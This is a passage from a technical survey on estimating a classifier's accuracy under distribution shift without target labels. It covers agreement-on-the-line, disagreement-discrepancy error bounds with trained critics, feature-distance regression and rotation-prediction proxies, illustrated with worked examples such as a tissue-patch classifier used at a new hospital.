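In tests on three shifts, Baek and colleagues found that ALine-D did well with a collection of fewer than 15 networks. With only three networks, its error on ImageNet-V2 was about 2.5 points. A developer with a single network can use copies saved during training as the collection. These copies gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for separately trained networks. Mixing architectures improved the estimates on two CIFAR shifts and worsened them on the satellite images.

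The approach also extends to F1 scores. For 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews, Baek and colleagues defined agreement as one model's F1 score when another model's answers are treated as correct. The agreement fit was 0.94, and ALine-D's F1 estimates were off by 0.028 on average.

### How far the method can check itself

Baek and colleagues use the agreement line both to estimate accuracy and to test whether to trust the estimate. A user can check without labels whether the agreements lie on a line, and if they don't, the accuracies probably don't either.

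The check worked on the hospital data. The agreement fit there was 0.226, so a user would have seen that the points did not lie close to a line and rightly distrusted the estimate. ALine-S was off by 8.3 percentage points on average and ALine-D by 5.5. On the shifts with strong fits, neither was off by more than 4.

On CIFAR-10.2 the agreements fit a line almost perfectly (0.996), but its slope differs from the accuracy line's. Baek and colleagues repeatedly drew ten networks at random and compared the two slopes. CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of the six strongly correlated shifts where the 95% interval for the difference, −0.120 to −0.030, excluded zero. For a network with 90% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% on CIFAR-10.2 and the accuracy line 75.7%. Both estimators were off by 3.9 points on average, the largest error among the shifts that passed the check.

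The interval also covers only the slopes, but the satellite example shows that intercepts matter just as much. On each of the six strongly correlated shifts, the small mismatches in the table put the agreement line above the accuracy line for every network with a source accuracy above about 62%. ALine-S is therefore more likely to overestimate the accuracy of a reasonably good network than to underestimate it.

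The fit of the agreement line measures only how closely the agreement rates follow that line. If only the labeling rule changes between source and target, every pair of networks agrees equally often on both. The agreement line is then the diagonal, its fit is perfect, and ALine-S predicts that target accuracy equals source accuracy, even if the true accuracy is much lower.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in simple regression models trained on the hospital data and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with artificially corrupted images as the target for the latter. Disagreement followed a line on both datasets, but prediction error showed no clear linear trend. Lee, Moniri and colleagues attribute this to a change in the labeling rule, which disagreement can't detect. On the hospital data,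 the check gave a warning with Baek and colleagues' networks but would not have with these simpler models, so whether it works can depend on the models as well as the shift.

Yu and colleagues describe a theory in which a change in the ratio of rare to dominant features also makes agreement diverge from accuracy. To produce such a change, researchers divided images by how much blue they contained.

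A high fit can also be an artifact of the collection of models. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, links spurious predictions of performance under shift to model collapse. This could happen if some models fail in training and form one tight cluster while the successful ones form another. Any two distant clusters give a fit near 1, even if accuracies within each cluster are unrelated. Plotting the points would reveal this.

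### What theory explains

For accuracy, a simple model produces an exact line. Miller and colleagues consider two classes, labeled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, whose inputs follow bell curves with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has source accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

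Suppose the shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance matrix by $\gamma^2$. The fraction in the brackets is then multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so the probit accuracies lie on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ and intercept zero. If the spread doubles and the means stay the same, the slope is 0.5. An accuracy of 97.7% then falls to 84%, and an accuracy of 84% falls to 69%.

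A shift that changes the direction of the means or the shape of the spread breaks this exact relationship. Adding independent random noise of equal strength to every pixel changes the shape of the spread, because the pixel values of real photographs vary together. Baek and colleagues added this noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and separately added noise with the same covariance as the photographs. The agreements followed a line more closely with the matched noise, as the model predicts for accuracy.

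The model does not cover agreement, however. Lee and colleagues analyze agreement for random features regression, which uses a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. The inputs are Gaussian, with different covariances in the source and target. The outputs are numbers, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' outputs. The paper derives exact formulas for the limit in which the number of training examples $n$, the number of random features $N$ and the input dimension all grow in proportion.

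Suppose two networks share their training data but have different random first layers, the number of features $N$ is larger than $n$, and training uses no regularization (no penalty on large weights). Their disagreement is then $n/(N-n)$ times a quantity that doesn't depend on $N$. Increasing $N$ from $2n$ to $3n$ therefore halves disagreement on both source and target, and networks of different widths fall on a straight line. Prediction error follows a line with the same slope, but its intercept can differ because error also includes parts that width doesn't affect. This contradicts Baek and colleagues' observation that the intercepts are nearly equal, though theirs also differ somewhat on some shifts.

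There is no line if the networks have the same random first layer and different training data, or if the network has fewer features than training examples. With regularization, the line is only approximate. The theory covers squared error in regression, whereas ALine uses classification accuracy after a probit transform, so the theory shows that a known mechanism can produce matching slopes but doesn't prove that ALine works.

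Calibration, which Jiang and colleagues used to explain why disagreement equals error, does not explain these lines either. Baek and colleagues' networks differ in architecture, and for most pairs agreement does not equal average accuracy on source or target. Plain agreement can also be useful where calibration is poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.926 between agreement and accuracy on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes) and 0.979 on RxRx1 (cell images). Calibration failed on both datasets, much more severely on RxRx1.

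### Neural networks and other kinds of model

Miller and colleagues' accuracy line holds for many kinds of model. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, for example, logistic regression, support vector machines, nearest-neighbor classifiers, random forests and neural networks all lie on one line. Baek and colleagues compared pairs of models within each family and found that agreement often followed a line too, but its slope and intercept matched those of the accuracy line only for neural networks. Random features models came close on some shifts, such as CIFAR-10.2.

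Baek and colleagues don't explain this, but a plausible reason is that models in the other families don't diverge by the right amount under shift. For the lines to match, two models must disagree more as accuracy falls, which requires them to make different mistakes on the new data. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given training set, so separate runs produce nearly identical models. These models agree on almost all source and target inputs, so their agreement line stays near the diagonal while their accuracy drops.

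Results with foundation models support this explanation. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested linear classifiers trained on features from CLIP, the image and text model described earlier. Linear models trained directly on CIFAR-10 pixels had not shown matching lines, but linear models trained on CLIP's features did when each model started from different random weights. The classifier therefore doesn't have to be a deep network, although a deep network produced its inputs.

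### Fine-tuned foundation models

Developers often adapt a foundation model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on task data. Fine-tuned copies of one model stay close to the original and may make the same mistakes on target data. The 2024 paper compared three ways to make the copies differ: random starting weights for the linear head (the last layer, which turns the model's features into an answer), a different order of training examples, and a different subset of them. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% when the true score is 50% counts as a 10% error.

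| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10C (CLIP) | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Random heads gave the best estimates on all four. Copies that differed only in the order or subset of examples agreed too often on the target, which put their line too close to the diagonal. Their agreements were still strongly correlated, so they would have passed the self-check. This resembles Lee and colleagues' finding that disagreement behaves differently when networks differ only in their training data, although their setting is much simpler.

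The choice of method matters less the further the copies move from the original. All three methods gave matching lines for ResNet18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs (passes through the data), and for language models that generated answers word by word instead of selecting a passage.

The collection can also come from several different foundation models. Language models fine-tuned from the GPT, OPT and Llama families lay on a single accuracy line, and agreement between pairs from different families followed it closely. This is less likely to work for images, because earlier research found that vision models pretrained in different ways follow different accuracy lines. The language models had at most seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Without fine-tuning, successive checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B showed only a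 weak correlation between source and target in both F1 score and agreement.

With random heads and several base models, an agreement fit below 0.95 was a useful warning that ALine-S might be inaccurate. Its estimates were off by 0.4% to 14% on the shifts above this cutoff and by 6% to 72% on the twelve below it, where ATC was usually better. Even a fit of 0.93 was too low on CIFAR-100 photographs with glass blur, where ALine-S was off by 63%. The smallest error below the cutoff, 6%, was on the hospital data, which had the lowest fit of all at 0.59.

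### Networks adapted to the target

Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on unlabeled target inputs as they arrive. Many methods change the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals using statistics stored during training. The simplest method replaces the stored statistics with those of the target inputs. Another method, TENT, also adjusts these layers to make the network's predictions more confident.

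Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that adaptation can restore the lines where they had broken down. On the hospital data, TENT raised the agreement fit from 0.15 to 0.97 and the accuracy fit from 0.33 to 0.97. ALine-D's average estimation error fell from 13.5 points to 2.3, and the networks' average error rate fell from 34% to 14%.

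Kim and colleagues trace the improvement to the conditions in Miller and colleagues' theorem. They compared source and target signals in the layer just before the final classifier, using CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise as the target. Replacing the batch normalization statistics raised the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) from 0.69 to 0.99 for the directions of the class means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the shapes of the covariance matrices. The remaining shift was mostly a change of scale. From that change, the theorem predicts a slope of 0.751, close to the 0.758 fitted to the measured accuracies.

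Networks can fall close to the line and still do poorly on the target. After adapting to one type of noise on ImageNet photographs, networks were still about 40 points less accurate than on the source, but the drop could now be predicted from their source accuracy.

The improvement depends on the network and the adaptation method. Networks with a different kind of normalization benefited less consistently. A method that adapts only the final classifier left the agreement fit at 0.46 on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. Replacing the statistics did not reduce ALine-D's error on corrupted ImageNet photographs (6.0 points before, 6.1 after), and TENT did not reduce it on the wildlife photographs.

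Adapted networks that differ only in settings such as the learning rate tend to lie on the same line, so a developer can choose the settings that give the highest source accuracy. For TENT on the hospital data, the settings chosen this way came within 0.6 points of the best available target accuracy on average. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the average gap was 4 points, partly because networks adapted with very small learning rates did not lie on the line.

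Developers still need source data to compute agreement after adaptation, though Kim and colleagues found that 5% of the original amount gave nearly the same estimates. The estimate also applies only to the adapted network, so a hospital that has to keep its approved classifier unchanged would not learn how accurate that classifier is.

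## Upper bounds on error from a classifier trained to disagree

Methods based on confidence and agreement estimate accuracy, and their estimates can be too high or too low. An upper bound on error is a number that the true error should not exceed, except with a small stated probability. For the hospital that requires 85% accuracy, a bound of 12% would justify installing the classifier, provided the assumptions behind the bound hold. A bound of 38% would not show whether the classifier meets the requirement, because the true error could be 35% or 5%.

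Rosenfeld and Garg developed the bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* because existing estimates, though accurate on average, overestimated accuracy most where the true accuracy was lowest. Someone using a model at one new hospital gets only one estimate and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Their method, DIS², gives a valid upper bound on the error for far more shifts than the existing estimators do, but its values are usually further from the true error.

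### Why older bounds are usually vacuous

The standard bound from learning theory, mentioned earlier, goes back to papers that Shai Ben-David and other coauthors published in 2006 and 2010. Let $\epsilon_T(g,h)$ and $\epsilon_S(g,h)$ be the shares of target and source inputs on which classifiers $g$ and $h$ disagree, and let $\epsilon_T(f)$ and $\epsilon_S(f)$ be the errors of the classifier under test. For every $f$ in a chosen set of classifiers $\mathcal H$,

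$$\epsilon_T(f)\le\epsilon_S(f)+\max_{g,h\in\mathcal H}\big|\epsilon_T(g,h)-\epsilon_S(g,h)\big|+\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is again the joint error of the best single classifier in $\mathcal H$. The middle term is the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence (some definitions double it). It refines the older $\mathcal H$-divergence, which measures how well a single classifier from $\mathcal H$ can tell source inputs from target inputs.

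Suppose a new dye lets a linear rule separate the new hospital's patches from the source patches. Let $g$ predict tumor on the new hospital's side of the boundary and normal on the other side, and let $h$ predict normal everywhere. They disagree on every target patch and no source patch, so the middle term is 100%. The bound is then at least 100% for every classifier, even a perfect one, which makes it vacuous.

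A deep network represents each input as hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes a separating rule easy to find. Even where the divergence is smaller, computing it requires searching over all pairs of classifiers, which is often intractable. Rosenfeld and Garg trace much of the looseness to the fact that the bound covers all classifiers in $\mathcal H$ at once, when a hospital needs a bound for only one.

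### Deriving the bound

DIS² fixes one member of the pair to be $f$ and searches only for the other, which is called the critic. The disagreement discrepancy between $f$ and a critic $h$ is their disagreement on target inputs minus their disagreement on source inputs:

$$\Delta(f,h)=\epsilon_T(f,h)-\epsilon_S(f,h).$$

It can be negative. If we put the true labels $y^*$ in place of the critic, disagreement becomes error, and

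$$\epsilon_T(f)=\epsilon_S(f)+\Delta(f,y^*).$$

This equation holds without any assumptions because it only adds and subtracts the source error. Its last term is the rise in error from source to target, which nobody can measure without target labels.

The method therefore trains a critic to agree with $f$ on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's answers were the true labels, the error of $f$ would rise by $\Delta(f,h)$. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the real rise is no larger than the one the trained critic implies, $\Delta(f,y^*)\le\Delta(f,h)$. It follows that

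$$\epsilon_T(f)\le\epsilon_S(f)+\Delta(f,h),$$

and we can measure everything on the right.

The measurements come from finite samples, so the final bound adds a margin. With $n_S$ labeled source examples and $n_T$ unlabeled target inputs, both held out from the critic's training, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\epsilon_T(f)\le\hat\epsilon_S(f)+\hat\Delta(f,h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

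The hats mark values measured on the samples. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. One target input can change the total by up to $1/n_T$, depending on whether the critic disagrees there. One source example can change it by up to $2/n_S$, because it counts as $+1/n_S$ if $f$ and the critic give the same wrong answer and as $-1/n_S$ if $f$ is right and the critic differs. The factor of four comes from squaring these ranges in the inequality.

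Suppose the source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with $f$ on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the bound is 33% plus the margin. The table gives the margin for $\delta=0.01$.

| Source examples | Target inputs | Margin (points) | Bound on error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.8 | 37.8 |
| 5,000 | 68 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| 5,000 | unlimited | 4.3 | 37.3 |
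| 50,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 35.5 |

Once there are a few thousand target inputs, adding labeled source data tightens the bound much more than adding target inputs. The second row is realistic for a small study, since some of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests had as few as 68 target images. They attribute their method's heavy underestimates of accuracy on some shifts to these small samples.

### The assumption about the critic

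If the critic for the crude tissue detector can be any of the four possible rules for a dark or pale patch, the largest discrepancy is 24 points, from the rule that never predicts tumor. Adding the source error of 20% gives a bound of 44%, ignoring sampling error. The true error was 12% under label shift, 23% under covariate shift and 36% under the new dye, so the bound holds in all three cases. The older bound adds $\lambda$ to the same 44%, so it is at least 32 points higher in each case.

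The assumption is false for the detector exactly when its true error exceeds 44%. In general, apart from sampling error, assuming that the critic's discrepancy is large enough is equivalent to assuming that the bound holds, as Rosenfeld and Garg say. The derivation restates the bound as a condition whose plausibility a user can judge.

Rosenfeld and Garg give two reasons for finding the condition plausible. First, the critic is trained to make $f$ look bad, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. Second, earlier studies found that linear classifiers on a network's features (the numbers it uses internally to represent an input) can remain accurate under large shifts. A linear critic on the same features should then be able to come close to the true labels or to something worse for $f$. Their argument favors simple explanations. If every simple rule that fits the source labels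 implies that $f$ does well on the target, they consider it more likely that $f$ has low error than that the true rule is complicated. The condition also has to hold only for the classifier under test.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that separates circles from squares and a cluster of unlabeled target points off to one side. A linear rule separates the cluster from the source points, so both older divergences are at their maximum. If the classifier's boundary cuts through the cluster, the critic can disagree with it on only about half of the target points, and the bound on error is about 50%. If the boundary lies where another simple rule can fit the source equally well and reverse every target prediction, the bound is 100%, which is reasonable because that rule could well be the true one.

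The assumption fails most clearly under concept shift. As with the agreement line, changing only the labeling rule leaves every disagreement unchanged, so the discrepancy is zero up to sampling error and the bound stays near the source error. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) make this dependence explicit by letting the source and target labels follow different rules. They replace $y^*$ with the single classifier that fits both best and obtain the same bound with $\lambda$ added. Computing $\lambda$ requires target labels, so they then follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming one labeling rule for both distributions, which sets $\lambda$ to zero.

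Researchers with target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption. If the measured target error is below $\hat\epsilon_S(f)+\hat\Delta(f,h)$ by a wide enough margin, either the assumption holds or a very unlikely sample has occurred. In the worked example with 5,000 samples of each kind, a one-in-a-million standard requires a margin of 10.5 points, so a measured error of at most 22.5% would confirm the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this standard to shifts with at least 500 target samples, excluding networks trained by the domain-adversarial methods described next. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the shifts when the critic used the network's features, and for 25.7% when it used only the network's raw scores, which give a tighter bound and so leave less room for the margin. The remaining shifts are undecided, because failing to confirm the assumption does not refute it.

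### Networks trained to hide the shift

Domain-adversarial training is a form of adaptation that penalizes a network if a second classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs by their features. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that it would undermine the critic. Any critic yields such a second classifier: call an input "source" if the critic agrees with $f$ on it, and "target" if it doesn't. On equal numbers of source and target inputs, the accuracy of this rule is

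$$\tfrac12\big(1-\epsilon_S(f,h)\big)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon_T(f,h)=\frac{1+\Delta(f,h)}{2}.$$

The critic in the worked example would tell source and target data apart 62.5% of the time. Suppose domain-adversarial training has made the features so similar that no such rule exceeds 55%. The discrepancy is then at most 10 points, and the bound falls from about 38% to about 23%. The training has limited the discrepancy a critic can achieve, but it hasn't necessarily reduced the error of $f$. If the true error is still 30%, the bound is wrong.

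The prediction was right for critics that use the network's raw scores. Their bounds were at least as high as the true error on 98.9% of shifts for networks trained in other ways, but on only 75% for domain-adversarial networks. A hospital that has adapted its classifier with domain-adversarial training therefore has reason to doubt a low bound.

### Features, logits and the validity score

Enlarging the set of possible critics makes the assumption safer and the bound looser, because adding critics can't lower the maximum. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take as input either the network's features or its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. A trained network's features tend to vary in few independent directions, often not many more than the number of classes, so the logits may retain most of the useful information. The table gives results on eleven image datasets, including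 the tissue patches.

| Critic's input | MAE, other training (points) | Coverage, other training | MAE, domain-adversarial (points) | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Logits, without the sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |

Rosenfeld and Garg recommend computing the bound from logits rather than features. For networks that are not domain-adversarial, this nearly halves the average gap between the bound and the true error, with almost no loss of coverage. A bound computed from features is so loose that it would rarely justify using a classifier. Without the margin, the result is a fairly good estimate of the error but no longer a bound.

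Logits can also lose the information about what has changed. In the earlier example of patches with two equally common textures, the error rises from 20% to 30% at a hospital that has only the second texture. If the two textures have the same logits, a critic that uses only logits can't distinguish them, so its discrepancy is zero and the bound is 20% plus the margin. A critic that uses the features can disagree with the classifier only on the second texture, which gives a discrepancy of 50 points, more than enough to cover the 10-point rise in error.

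Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most, from all of them down to 1 in 128. The bound shrank as they kept fewer directions, and eventually became invalid for many shifts. Near that point, the critic's agreement with $f$ on source data began to rise slowly and unevenly during training, whereas with more directions it had risen quickly to its maximum.

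Their validity score turns this into a number. If $a_i$ is the source agreement after the $i$-th pass through the data and the maximum comes after pass $m$, the score is

$$\frac{a_m}{a_1+\sum_{i=2}^m|a_i-a_{i-1}|}.$$

Agreement of 70%, 90% and 97% on successive passes gives a score of $97/(70+20+7)=1$. Agreement of 50%, 70%, 60% and 80% gives $80/(50+20+10+20)=0.8$, because of the drop on the third pass. The score requires no target labels, and across shifts it was roughly linearly related to how far the bound lay above or below the true error. A user can therefore reduce the number of directions kept until the score falls below a threshold. In their tests, this reduced the average gap but lowered coverage somewhat. The score was the first measure they tried, and they expect a better one exists.

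### The loss used to train the critic

The share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree changes in jumps, so gradient training can't maximize it directly. Researchers minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. On source inputs they use the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the class $f$ predicted. This pushes the critic toward agreement. It is less obvious what to use on target inputs. Chuang and colleagues, whose check models an earlier section described, minimized $\log p$. That has no lower limit, so training can reduce the loss indefinitely by becoming extremely sure on a few inputs while the critic still agrees with $f$ on most others. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed

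$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(s_j-\bar s\big)\Big),$$

where $s_j$ is the critic's raw score for the class that $f$ predicted and $\bar s$ is the average of its other scores. This loss is convex, and after division by $\log 2$ it is never smaller than the count of agreements that it replaces.

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues showed that this loss is not Bayes consistent, meaning that minimizing it does not always maximize the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. To maximize the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with $f$ on every input that is more common in the target than in the source, where the ratio $p_S(x)/p_T(x)$ is below 1. With $K$ classes, the critic that minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only where the ratio is below $K/(2K-2)$. That threshold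 is 1 for two classes, 0.75 for three and 0.56 for ten. A loss that Ginsberg and colleagues had used to detect harmful shifts has a threshold of $1/(K-1)$, or 0.11 for ten classes.

Suppose that, in a task with ten classes, one type of photograph makes up 6% of the source and 10% of the target. If the critic disagreed with $f$ on these photographs, the discrepancy would rise by four points. But their source-to-target ratio is 0.6, and at that ratio a critic trained with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees with $f$, so the bound is four points too low.

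Marchant and colleagues use $-\log(1-p)$ instead. This makes the best value of $p$ equal to $p_S(x)/(p_S(x)+p_T(x))$, which is 0.375 for this type of photograph. With two classes, the critic would give the other class 0.625 and disagree with $f$. Marchant and colleagues claim consistency for any number of classes, but their proof assumes that the most probable class has a probability above one half, which need not be true with more than two classes. If the remaining 0.625 is spread evenly over nine classes, each gets 0.07, so the class that $f$ predicted is still the most probable and the critic agrees with $f$. The loss is still at its minimum, because it depends only on $p$.

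The better argument for the replacement loss is experimental. Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with both losses on 130 combinations of shift and model, using linear critics on the logits. The replacement reached the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. A larger value is better because the bound requires the maximum, which a trained critic can exceed only through sampling error. The replacement's advantage grew when they altered the target data adversarially. With the replacement, the true error exceeded the bound at a rate closer to the chosen $\delta$ for most values of $\delta$, but for small $\delta$ the rate was too high with either loss. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had checked only networks that were not domain-adversarial, while the 130 combinations include some that are.

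There is also some evidence against the replacement. Rosenfeld and Garg had compared their loss with one that they attribute to Pagliardini and colleagues (2023), $\log\big(1+e^{s_j}/\sum_{c\ne j}e^{s_c}\big)$, which is algebraically equal to $-\log(1-p)$. With identical settings and random seeds, their own loss reached a higher discrepancy on average, although the other did very well on some shifts. The two papers' results therefore conflict on which loss is better in practice. A user can train critics with both, and Rosenfeld and Garg suggest selecting the better critic on one part of the held-out data and measuring its discrepancy on the rest.

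### Discounting the region where source and target overlap

Mishra and Liu warn of the opposite problem, a critic that is too pessimistic. Where source and target inputs look alike, training pushes the critic to agree with $f$ on the source and disagree on nearly identical target inputs. In their tests on 4,000 artificial two-dimensional datasets, critics trained in the usual way began to disagree with $f$ on source data as the overlap between source and target grew, and they disagreed more than necessary on the target.

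To address this, Mishra and Liu first train a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in importance weighting. They initialize the critic as a copy of $f$ and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by the domain classifier's probability that the input is from the target, so target inputs that resemble source data count for less. Source inputs keep their full weight. The theoretical bound for any given critic is no tighter than before, and Mishra and Liu attribute the whole improvement to finding a less pessimistic critic.

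This requires the extra assumption that, in the overlap region, the errors of $f$ make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The assumption held closely in their artificial data, but a change in the mix of familiar inputs can violate it. If $f$ misclassifies the photographs whose share rose from 6% to 10%, its errors on them make up 6% of the source and 10% of the target. Marchant and colleagues want the critic to disagree on these same inputs, which raises the bound, whereas the discount lowers it and so removes protection against subpopulation shift where it is needed.

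On ten image datasets and one of online comments, the discount reduced the average gap between the bound and the true accuracy from 15.3 points to 11.9 for networks that were not domain-adversarial, with critics on the logits. Coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, against a nominal 99% ($\delta = 0.01$). When the discount made a previously valid bound invalid, the bound missed the true accuracy by only 2.5 points on average. For domain-adversarial networks the gap shrank from 8.8 points to 7.4, but coverage was 73.3%. Domain-adversarial training creates a large overlap, which the domain classifier then detects, so the discount is largest for the networks on which the critic already performs worst.

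## Statistics of the whole dataset and self-supervised proxy tasks

Unlike the trained critic, which compares one classifier's behavior on one source and one target, other methods use many datasets. They plot each dataset as a point, with a statistic that needs no labels on one axis and the classifier's accuracy on the other. If the points for labeled datasets lie close to a line, we can use that line to estimate the classifier's accuracy on an unlabeled dataset from its statistic.

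Labeled source data give only one point on that line, so the slope has to come from elsewhere. DoC's statistic is already in percentage points, and the method sets the slope to 1. A distance between two sets of features has no natural slope. It can rank datasets from probably easy to probably hard, but turning it into a percentage requires other labeled, shifted datasets that resemble the target. Such datasets are scarce, so researchers usually make them by altering labeled images.

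### Regressing accuracy on feature distance

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, start from a labeled set that resembles the training data but shares no images with it. They make many copies of the set and alter each one differently. For each copy, they replace the backgrounds with pieces of a random photograph, then apply three alterations drawn from six, including rotation, brightness and sharpness. The objects in the images stay the same, so the original labels still apply and the classifier's accuracy on each copy can be measured.

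They then measure how far each copy lies from the training data. The features are the activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer. If $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the mean and covariance of the features on the training data, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are those on the copy, the Fréchet distance is

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma)^{1/2}\big).$$

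For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Across the copies, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both handwritten digits and photographs of 12 kinds of object.

Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to these points. They also trained a small neural network that takes the distance, the mean and a compressed form of the covariance as input. The table compares the estimates from both methods with the true accuracy on five real datasets, and with a simple rule that counts every prediction with confidence above 0.7 as correct.

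| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The line is off by 7.3 points on average, the network by 2.1 and the confidence rule by 7.9. The confidence rule was the most accurate method on the three photograph sets, but a threshold of 0.9 made it much worse on them, and Deng and Zheng had no way to choose the threshold without labels. ATC later provided a way by setting the threshold on source data.

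The line failed on Caltech because its images have plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to recognize but differ greatly from the cluttered training photographs. The distance is therefore large, and the line predicts low accuracy. The network did better, probably because it also receives the mean and covariance and could learn that some large distances are harmless. However, it needs more data. Deng and Zheng trained it on 2,000 altered copies of the digits and 1,000 of the photographs, while the line was already stable with 50 copies.

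Choosing how to alter the copies amounts to assuming a kind of shift. Suppose we make copies for the crude tissue detector by darkening pale patches at random. Darkening 60% of them makes 84% of all patches dark, as at the new hospital, and lowers the accuracy to 62%. This copy has the same feature statistics as the hospital's patches, so a regression that fits the copies exactly predicts 62% accuracy for the hospital. That is close to the true accuracy of 64% under the new dye, which also darkens patches, but it is 15 points too low under covariate shift and 26 too low under label shift. Every copy has the same class frequencies as the original set, so none is an example of label shift.

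Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method assumes the alterations approximate real variation, and that it still returns an estimate when the target contains entirely different classes. *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data* (2023) argues against describing a whole dataset with one value, because its images may come from several distributions. For example, a target with a few very strange images among familiar ones can have the same distance as one that is mildly unfamiliar throughout, even though the classifier's accuracy on them may differ.

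### Accuracy at predicting rotations

A self-supervised task is one whose correct answers come from the data themselves. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, replace the feature distance with accuracy on such a task, which is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Their network learns rotation prediction and object classification together, with a shared body and a separate final layer for each task. On an unlabeled target set, they rotate every image in all four ways and count the correct rotation predictions.

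They argue that both tasks depend on the same features, so a shift that makes the features less suitable should lower accuracy on both. The correlation between rotation accuracy and object accuracy was 0.977 across 500 altered versions of CIFAR-10 test images and 0.883 across 500 altered sets of everyday photographs. A line fitted to the altered sets gave the following estimates on real data.

| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Estimate from rotation (%) |
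|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| USPS | 65.5 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.2 | 91.9 |
| Caltech | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| Pascal | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet | 87.8 | 91.0 |

The rotation estimate for Caltech is much better than the one from feature distance, perhaps because a plain background doesn't make it harder to see which way up an object is. The rotation estimate for CIFAR-10.1 is less useful than it looks, because the network's accuracy fell by 6.6 points from 94.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the estimate predicted a fall of only 2.9 points.

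Rotation accuracy also can't replace labels for choosing between networks. Deng, Gould and Zheng list rotation accuracy and object-recognition accuracy for five network designs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. VGG19 and VGG11 had the best rotation accuracy but were the worst at recognizing objects, and the rank correlation across all five is −0.6. Five networks with similar accuracies are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the line relating the two accuracies differs between networks, so each needs its own fit.

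In Deng, Gould and Zheng's tests, adding rotation prediction as a second task did not reduce object accuracy. Accuracy on jigsaw puzzles made from the images correlated with object accuracy almost as well (0.953 to 0.958), but training on the puzzles lowered object accuracy by about two points. The developer has to include either task during training, so the method doesn't apply to a classifier that is already trained. The rotation must also be recognizable. Deng, Gould and Zheng mention balls and airplanes as cases where even people can't tell. A patch of lymph node tissue has no right way up either, so the method looks unsuitable for the tissue classifier.

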